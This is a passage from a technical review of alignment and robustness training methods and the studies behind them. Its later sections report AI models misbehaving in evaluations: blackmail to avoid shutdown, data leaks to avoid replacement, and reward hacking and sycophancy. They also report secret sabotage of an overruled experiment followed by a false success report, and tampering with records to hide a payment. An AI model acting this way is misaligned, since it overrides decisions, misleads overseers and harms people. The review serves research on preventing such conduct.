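| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 72.0 | 70.0 |

These gains are much larger than those in DomainBed's seven-dataset averages, where no method beat ERM by even one point. But group DRO also lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Some of the gain comes from model selection. For reweighting and group DRO, researchers had group labels for the validation data and could choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. For ERM, they had no group labels. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 16 points higher in *Change is Hard*, so it depends a lot on how researchers tune and select the model.

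The difference between known groups and new environments also explains the exception in WILDS. CivilComments labels each comment by the groups it mentions, such as women, Muslims or Black people, and the same groups occur in training and testing, so the test is close to what group DRO optimizes for. A new hospital isn't a mixture of the old hospitals, so optimizing for the worst of the old ones may not help. In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), group DRO did worse than ERM on four of five WILDS tasks, and ERM did well on all of them except CivilComments. But known groups don't guarantee a gain, since one of the four tasks where group DRO did worse was estimating wealth from satellite images in regions that the training data already covered.

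## Invariance penalties and preference objectives compared in alignment training

In most of the image benchmarks, only the pictures' appearance changes between environments, so an invariance penalty has little to fix. Such a penalty seems better suited to safety training. A model may refuse to write the fake bank notice from the earlier example but agree when the user says it is for a novel. The framing is a misleading cue, and a developer can produce as many framings of a request as needed.

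### One request in several framings

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the framings of a request as environments. A program can check the answers to some framings, such as a multiple-choice question about how to respond. For open-ended framings, such as a role-play meant to get around refusals, another language model has to judge the answer, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

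V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments, whichever environment is more trustworthy. With one checkable framing (loss R_c) and one open-ended framing (loss R_o), its objective is

½(R_c + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_c − R_o)²,

and the gradient is

½[1 − λ(R_o − R_c)] · ∇R_c + ½[1 + λ(R_o − R_c)] · ∇R_o.

Each training step moves against the gradient, which normally lowers both losses. But if the model does better on the checkable framing and λ is greater than 1/(R_o − R_c), the first coefficient is negative, and the step raises R_c.

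Suppose R_c is 0.1 and R_o is stuck at 0.6, which puts the threshold at λ = 2. With λ = 4, the objective is lowest when R_c rises to 0.35, so the model gives worse answers to the multiple-choice question and is no safer in the role-play.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), uses a one-sided penalty, λ(R_o − R_c)², and treats R_c as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. The full gradient becomes

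½ · ∇R_c + [½ + 2λ(R_o − R_c)] · ∇R_o.

The penalty now acts only on the open-ended loss. The checkable framing can still get worse because both framings share one network, but the penalty no longer rewards this. If the open-ended answers score much better than the checkable ones, the penalty lowers the open-ended score. This is meant to stop the model from pleasing the judge with unsafe answers, but it would also penalize answers that really are better.

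### Large gains on new framings

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mix of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and math problems. Their basic method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The table shows the percentage of problems that the trained models answered correctly under every framing, for framings that did not occur in training.

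| Method | Safety | Moral dilemmas | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

The safety figures correspond to 14 of 102 requests for plain training, 9 for V-REx and 62 for AIR, so chance could explain V-REx's deficit but not AIR's gain. V-REx also did worse than plain training on all three subjects when the researchers replaced GRPO with a related method, GSPO. AIR again helped a lot on safety and moral dilemmas, but it lowered the math score from 54.9 to 51.3 percent.

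It is less clear that V-REx failed for the reason the derivation gives. The rewards for safety answers span less than six points, so the threshold for λ is at least 0.17. AIR worked best with a λ of about 0.001, and a V-REx run with a similar λ would be far below the threshold. The published accuracies also combine all the framings, so they don't show whether accuracy fell on the checkable ones.

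The new framings came from different language models and a different procedure, but they covered the same three subjects. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether aligned behavior would carry over to a new kind of request or from chat to tools. AIR also needs a framing of each request that a program can check, which is easy for math, possible for many refusals, and hard for something like tactful advice. Both penalties compare scores rather than answers, so a model could satisfy them by making different mistakes equally often in the two framings.

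A good checkable framing can make up for a very bad judge. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". A model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce the phrases without becoming safer, while the model trained with AIR also scored well with a proper judge.

An earlier experiment found that a V-REx-style variance penalty helps. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to split the training data into two groups with rewards as different as possible, and penalized the policy for the difference. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred their model to one trained with ordinary PPO in 40 percent of comparisons and preferred the PPO model in 26 percent; the rest were ties. Without the variance penalty, the figures were 31 and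 30 percent.

The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues used one reward model for all the data, so neither group had a more reliable score that applying the penalty would sacrifice. Their groups also separate easy prompts from hard ones, which makes the method closer to group DRO than to training for invariance to framing. The full method also did well on new data, but they measured the penalty's separate contribution only on the kinds of data used in training.

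### Reward models that can't tell the domains apart

A developer can also build invariance into the reward model. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume the developer has preference labels in one domain but only unlabeled prompts and answers in another. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the reward model's representations of the two domains. The reward model learns to predict the labels while reducing this distance.

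They support the method with a bound:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + (K/2) · distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change. This looks like the Ben-David bound without its last term, λ, which measures whether any single predictor works in both domains. Leaving that term out is safe only if similar answers have the same ranking in both domains, which unlabeled data cannot show.

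Wu and Choudhury themselves give an example of what can go wrong. The model has to find the odd one out among several foods, which is a vegetable among fruits in the labeled domain and a fruit among vegetables in the new domain. The model can align its representations of the two domains and still learn to reward whatever is "not fruit", which is always wrong in the new domain.

The experiments tested four kinds of transfer with a small model, Gemma-2b. The first three rows of the table show accuracy in percent, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

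| Transfer | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| 10 labeled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The design of the first three tests largely guarantees that the ranking stays the same. The researchers translated or rewrote existing answers and kept the human verdicts, and in the third test the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same dataset. The essay test is the most realistic, because a good essay needs different qualities from a good fragment. In that test, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model with labels for whole essays. A simpler method, which also trained the network to write the preferred answers from the old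 domain, did slightly better.

DIAL needs examples from the new domain, so it can't prepare a model for a task nobody anticipated. It can instead help when a policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. In a small experiment, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's latest answers as the new domain after each round of PPO. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts that tested whether it complied or refused appropriately.

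### Naming the misleading cue, or the right one

PRISM needs no data from the new domain, but the developer has to list the cues that the reward should ignore. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use simple rules to measure length and variety of vocabulary, and have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The loss for a pair of answers with rewards r_w and r_l is

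−log σ(r_w − r_l − λ₁K) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each cue).

K is near 1 if the two answers are alike in the listed cues and near 0 if they are very different. Pairs of similar length and tone therefore need a larger difference in reward, so the model must learn what else makes one answer better. The last term directly discourages rewards that rise or fall with a cue.

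On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, PRISM scored 87.8 percent, compared with 87.0 for the next best model. An ordinary reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data scored 84.7, and is probably the more relevant comparison. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, PRISM led 71.0 to 70.1. Its rewards there had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

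Removing these correlations did not make the model reliable. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, it chose the right answer 46.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the best competitor scored 53.0 percent. Some misleading cue may still have influenced it too much. The cues to ignore also include helpfulness as rated by GPT-4o, which is odd because a reward for a helpful assistant should correlate with helpfulness.

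Judges can instead state which feature mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box big enough for some toys. In every training comparison, the judge prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so the data fit a preference for red boxes just as well as a preference for large boxes. The judge can resolve this ambiguity by adding the reason "because it picks up the large box".

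Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the robot's behavior, the task description and the reason into vectors φ, θ and ψ. The reward is φ·θ, and the part of it that lies along the reason is

(φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖².

Training makes this part of the reward predict the verdict on its own, and makes the rest of the reward equal, or at least closer to equal, for the two options. A reason such as "avoids collisions" has the same vector in every task, so what the model learned about it can carry over to a new one. How much the reason counts in the new task depends on ψ·θ, the similarity between the reason and the task description according to a fixed language model. If the two vectors are at right angles, the reason has no effect.

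Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when colors were swapped or tasks changed, and up to twice the success rate on new tasks. They used simulated robots, so the method still needs to be tested on language models. It fits the impossibility results well, because the judge supplies information that the comparisons don't contain, but it assumes that judges know and report their real reasons.

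### Making a model consistently wrong

Some training methods only require the model to agree with itself, without any labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven of them at the UK AI Security Institute. They applied them to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking exploits flaws in how a task is scored.
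- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on narrow examples, such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation is reliance on a misleading cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem.

Two of the methods closely resemble invariance training. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers a plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains a cue that tends to trigger misbehavior. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to match its internal activations, rather than its answers, across the two prompts. The table shows the average change in the misbehavior rate, in percentage points.

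| Misbehavior | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. These models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so training for consistency spread the sycophancy to other prompts. Earlier studies had found that both methods reduce sycophancy, but those studies started with models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly fine. Similarly, Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version.

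They suggest that consistency training suppresses reward hacking because that behavior varies a lot across situations, while sycophancy follows a stable pattern of praise and agreement. But consistency may not be the whole explanation. Training models on their own answers, with no selection or comparison, also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. It lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, while a method in which the models first revised their answers raised sycophancy by 7.8 points.

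The effects also went beyond the misbehavior under study. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Researchers had trained these models to misbehave, and models that learn to misbehave by accident might react differently. Still, a developer who uses consistency training should first check that the behavior on plain prompts is good. AIR is less exposed to this problem because it ties the other framings to answers that a program has checked.

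### Five objectives on the same shifts

None of this shows how much the choice of preference objective matters. Karouzos and colleagues compared five objectives on the three shifts described earlier (Reddit to news, engineering to cooking, and cybercrime to violence). Besides DPO, PPO and GRPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term. They also tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only imitates given answers, but they didn't test SRPO.

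The next table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the summaries of Llama-3.1-8B to the human-written ones, in percent, after training only on Reddit data.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, specialize too much in the original domain. They expect GRPO to be more robust because it trains on the current policy's own answers. But DPO, GRPO and PPO are within two points of each other on news, and ORPO did more than 20 points worse than any of them. DPO's gap between Reddit and news is large because it did so well on Reddit, and PPO's is negative because PPO made the model worse on Reddit. A developer who cares about news therefore has little reason to prefer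 one of these three over the others.

Data from the new domain made a much bigger difference. In pseudo-labeling, a larger model writes an answer to each new prompt, and training treats that answer as better than the original human one. With pseudo-labeled news articles, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1 to 78.5 percent. SFT on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4 percent without any preference objective.

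This could reflect the quality of the larger model's writing, so Karouzos and colleagues also had that model write summaries of Reddit posts. Training on those raised the win rate on news to only 44.2 percent for SFT and 62.9 percent for DPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from the data being about news, and a tenth of that data was enough. The order of training also mattered. SFT on human summaries of news and then of Reddit posts gave a win rate of 56.4 percent on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2 percent.

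The test somewhat favors pseudo-labeling. DPO trained the model to prefer the larger model's summaries to the human ones, and the judge then compared the model's output with human summaries. SFT never used the human summaries as bad examples, so this can't explain SFT's result, but an AI judge may also favor the larger model's style.

Karouzos and colleagues say that the adaptation strategy often matters more than the objective, though their results show that the objective can also make a large difference. On requests about violence, OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers 95.6 percent of the time after SFT on pseudo-labeled data. Further training with DPO on the same kind of data cut this to 63.1 percent, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95. Without pseudo-labels, KTO reached 76.5 percent and DPO 58.1. The safety score is the share of answers that an automated filter didn't flag, so a model could get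 a perfect score by refusing every request.

On cooking questions, the models seemed to lose almost nothing from training on engineering questions, partly because the judge accepted answers that treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the researchers told the judge to penalize such answers, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering questions fell from 61.5 to 57.6 percent, while that of the DPO model with pseudo-labeled cooking data rose from 75.5 to 79.0 percent.

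### More wins, less variety

Pseudo-labeling made the summaries from some training methods much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and scored how much those 16 differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO 0.24. With pseudo-labeled news data, SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO stayed at 0.22 and 0.25.

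The models had learned the larger model's stock phrasing. Their summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argues or recommends. About 10 percent of the pseudo-labeled model's summaries followed this template exactly, nearly the same share as the larger model's, compared with 0.2 percent of human summaries. The judge compares one summary at a time with a human one, so it can't detect repetition across summaries.

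Uniform summaries of news may be acceptable, but they are a bad sign for a developer who wants the model to learn what makes an answer good. The high win rate shows that the larger model's style works on news, but the trained model could still do poorly on another new task.

### When the labels come from a weaker model

Pseudo-labeling relies on a stronger model, and for the most capable models there isn't one. By contrast, Le and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a weaker model that had first learned from correct labels in the same dataset.

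A strong model's advantage over its weak teacher can shrink on unfamiliar data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback was 1.7 points more accurate than its 1-billion-parameter teacher on that dataset, but only 0.6 points more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general features from pretraining with dataset-specific ones. Their method for preventing this, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal states and those of the pretrained model. With this penalty, the gains rose to 2.3 points on UltraFeedback and 4.4 points on Anthropic's data.

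Simpler ways of staying close to the original model also helped. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, they measured the strong model's lead over its teacher on two other datasets:

| Method | Anthropic helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 8.2 | 7.9 |

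Unlike an invariance penalty, ANCHOR doesn't need several environments or data from the new task, but it assumes that the pretrained model's features are already useful for that task. Its penalty must also be weak enough for the model to learn, and the weakest of the three that Le and colleagues tried worked best.

Even so, ANCHOR's models were on average 5.45 points less accurate on unseen datasets than strong models trained on correct labels for those datasets. Training the strong model on correct labels from the original dataset, instead of weak ones, closed only 0.23 points of this gap, leaving 5.22.

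## How training data and pretraining affect transfer from chat to agents

In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, examples from the new domain often improved transfer more than the choice of objective did. A developer who turns a chat model into an agent may not have such examples, because nobody knows in advance which situations the agent will face. Several groups have therefore kept the training method much the same and changed what the training examples teach, or the text the model is trained on before them.

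### Training on refusals and training on reasons

Agentic misalignment is harmful behavior by a model that works on its own with tools. In the best-known test, a model reads a company's email and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn, et al., 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and which training stopped it.

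Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded misbehavior in agentic tasks, other parts of training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap, since almost all of Claude 4's safety data were ordinary chats without tools. They think that in situations unlike those chats, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of the safety training applied only to the Claude character.

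The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Misbehavior fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new data. Kutasov and colleagues count this result against both of the other explanations. But that training used only environments meant to make the model harmless, so the result can't show whether training for coding or other skills had encouraged the misbehavior.

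To find out what would close the gap, they used supervised fine-tuning to train Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
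| Similar scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row turned down an unethical option very similar to the ones in the tests, yet the rate fell by only a third. For the third row, the researchers told the response-writing model to think about its ethical obligations, then removed this instruction before training. The new responses reached the same decisions but also explained them. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

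In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier outage, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the change of format. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, not much lower than with no added data.

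The advice model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, ahead of the models trained on scenarios like the tests. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Released models differ in many other ways, though, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

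The advice data were closer to the tests than their format suggests, because the procedure for generating them started from a description of the failure, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests. The experiment therefore shows that good behavior can carry over from chat to action on a problem the developer already knows about. The only evidence for problems nobody has thought of is the broader assessment, which also covers a limited set of failures.

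A simpler change was to add tool definitions to the chats used in reinforcement learning for safety. The tools were never useful for the user's request, but misbehavior in the agent tests fell faster when the chats included them. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction substantial in its introduction and the improvement "small but significant" in its results section. The researchers also made the system prompts more varied, so the tool definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

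Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on single-turn advice improved behavior on all four safety tests, two of which involved tools, though some of the gains were mild. The researchers also tried a bounded variant of DPO instead of supervised training, using similar data with a rejected answer added for each prompt. The DPO variant was sometimes slightly better, but it was harder to keep stable.

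They also found that such tests can mislead. Training on the advice data, which contained no tool calls, sometimes made the model worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which looks like a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary training data helped.

### The same fine-tuning with different results

Even good examples can fit more than one rule, as the CoinRun levels did. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which rule a model learns by adding midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model first trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its spec, which is a document describing how it should behave, and then on chats that demonstrate the behavior.

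Their simplest experiment used fine-tuning chats that express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

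The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

Since the fine-tuning data and the loss were identical, neither can explain the difference between the two models. The experiment used supervised training, but a preference objective would not determine how a model behaves on other topics either, because comparisons of cheeses contain no information about art or politics. The solutions of DPO, IPO and SRPO also all include the reference policy, which midtraining changes.

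The cheese result is less robust than it looks. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it as closely as the published materials allowed with six models. Documents about American values can make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese chats, so they measured how much more the documents did when the chats followed:

(effect of the documents with cheese chats) − (effect of the documents without them).

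This difference was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, borderline in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. With Llama, the difference was clear for American values but absent for affordability. They trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues used four training runs, but the effect evidently depends a lot on the model.

The result for agents held up better. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, including an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data were single-turn chats, but in the tests the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table shows how often it did something harmful.

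| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got similar rates.

The documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same rate of harmful behavior. But when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on many chats with written-out reasoning, its rate approached zero with or without the documents. Only a harder test could show whether the documents still help at that point.

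Li and colleagues also compared specs that shared the same five rules. One version explained the reasons for each rule, and another of equal length added more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of this failure from 20 to 2 percent, while the more detailed rules cut it to 12 percent. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that examples work better when they include the reasons.

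### A negative result at OpenAI

OpenAI tested a different kind of midtraining, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). In that earlier study, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. When stories and articles about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of the data, the models chose the harmful action in 9 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 45 percent without them. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. A large difference remained after fine-tuning and DPO.

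OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether this would work in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

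On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. That order did not hold in chat. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on the two kinds of documents behaved similarly. On one of the others, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. Both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither kind. In the agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

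OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have helped more than the documents' specific content did. A model trained on descriptions of AI behavior, good or bad, may more easily learn from later training what to avoid. That would explain why documents about badly behaved AIs did not make the model worse in chat, but the experiment didn't test this. A control model trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject would have helped do so.

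### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Documents about | Training afterwards | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's spec and the reasons for it | Chats that demonstrate the spec | Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and fictional AIs that follow it | General chats | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
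| Google DeepMind | Gemini's intended traits | Chats that show the traits | Improvement on most safety tests, but not all |
| OpenAI | AIs in many invented situations | Math, coding and reasoning, no safety training | No clear difference |

OpenAI's documents gave the AI's reasons for its choice, but they did not describe one consistent character that the model was supposed to become, which may have made them less useful. The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues did in their scaling test, and roughly as many as Anthropic in its largest set of documents. The use of fiction doesn't explain it either, because just 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehavior in another of Anthropic's experiments.

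The later training is a more likely explanation. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, documents without suitable chats achieved much less than documents with them. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so nothing in the later stages connected the stories to the model's own behavior. Anthropic did get improvements when only general chats followed the documents, but those chats came from its production training and, in the experiments it describes in detail, included at least some safety examples.

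Baines and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the later stages matter. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. A charter tells the AI to choose crews by their qualifications and recent workload, but the AI could instead choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

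This is roughly what training should do, since choosing the cheapest crew fits all of the new examples and following the charter fits only 98 percent. The documents decided the outcome when the examples fit both rules, but lost most of their influence once some examples fit only one. This is still a practical worry, because 2 percent of a developer's real training examples could easily reward the wrong behavior.

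The model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. Similarly, Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them.

The effect of the documents also depended on the method of later training. In a Gemma model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised training came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning came next. Both methods used situations where the two rules agreed. A similar difference separates Li and colleagues, who used supervised training, from OpenAI, which used reinforcement learning. It can't fully explain their different results, because in Anthropic's experiments the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning. However,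 Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. OpenAI's agent tests included impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods prevent this kind of behavior. The results partly agree on the test most like Anthropic's, a version of the blackmail scenario that OpenAI counted among its chat tests. In that test, the model that had read about good AIs behaved better than the one that had read about bad AIs.

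The obvious next experiment is to combine Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's later training, and OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's later training. Until someone does this, it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

Documents are still not a substitute for examples. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that demonstrated only five of the seven charter rules that could decide a choice. Their largest model learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised its correct choices from 19 to 53 percent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 percent. The documents therefore helped the models transfer to behavior the fine-tuning never showed, but too little for a developer to rely on.

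The agent result from Li and colleagues was also sensitive to contrary examples. When 2 percent of the chats were changed to oppose the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent. The documents still helped, since the rate without them was 65 percent. When 20 percent of the chats opposed the spec, the model with the documents took harmful actions as often as the original model.

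### Predicting how far bad behavior spreads

The earlier two-prompt example used a number k for how strongly training on one prompt affects behavior on another. Estimating k before training would be very useful. Research on emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples such as insecure code or bad medical advice leads to broad misbehavior, suggests a way to do this.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked at the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for a given text. Before any harmful training, they averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average, using

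distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers then trained the model on the harmful examples, and another model scored how harmful its answers were. In all twelve combinations of model and training data, answers to nearby prompts became more harmful than answers to distant ones. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. In the models without harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

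These correlations make prediction look easier than it is. They use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. They also come from the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. Distance also failed to predict how harmfulness changed when the researchers reworded a prompt. To predict those changes, they had to fit a separate direction in activation space to scores from a model that had already received the harmful training, so this method can't replace a test done before training.

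The format of the examples also mattered. The researchers rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Turning advice into code reduced misalignment on the standard test questions by about half on average, while turning code into advice increased it. This result is plausible if the test questions resemble requests for advice.

It isn't clear whether good behavior spreads in the same way. Anthropic's advice data looked very different from its agent tests but worked as well as much larger datasets that resembled the tests. Perhaps the advice data and the tests were close in activation space despite their different formats, or perhaps distance matters less when the examples include reasons. Nobody seems to have measured this. The experiments on emergent misalignment used supervised training and chat prompts, so they don't show how far good or bad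 behavior would carry over to tool use.

Later training can also weaken good behavior even when the training data contains no harmful examples. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer ordinary questions with a search tool. Under normal conditions, the models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, but the training made their searches much less safe under adversarial prompts.

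### What still went wrong in summer 2026

Anthropic's newer models rarely or never blackmail anyone in the original tests, so researchers have looked for other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put recent models from six companies into simulated workplaces and found several such failures.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove parts of a model related to introspection, and the project lead has told it that the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered anyway in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. Only one other model interfered in secret, in a single run. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told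 the team.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to clean up company records that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

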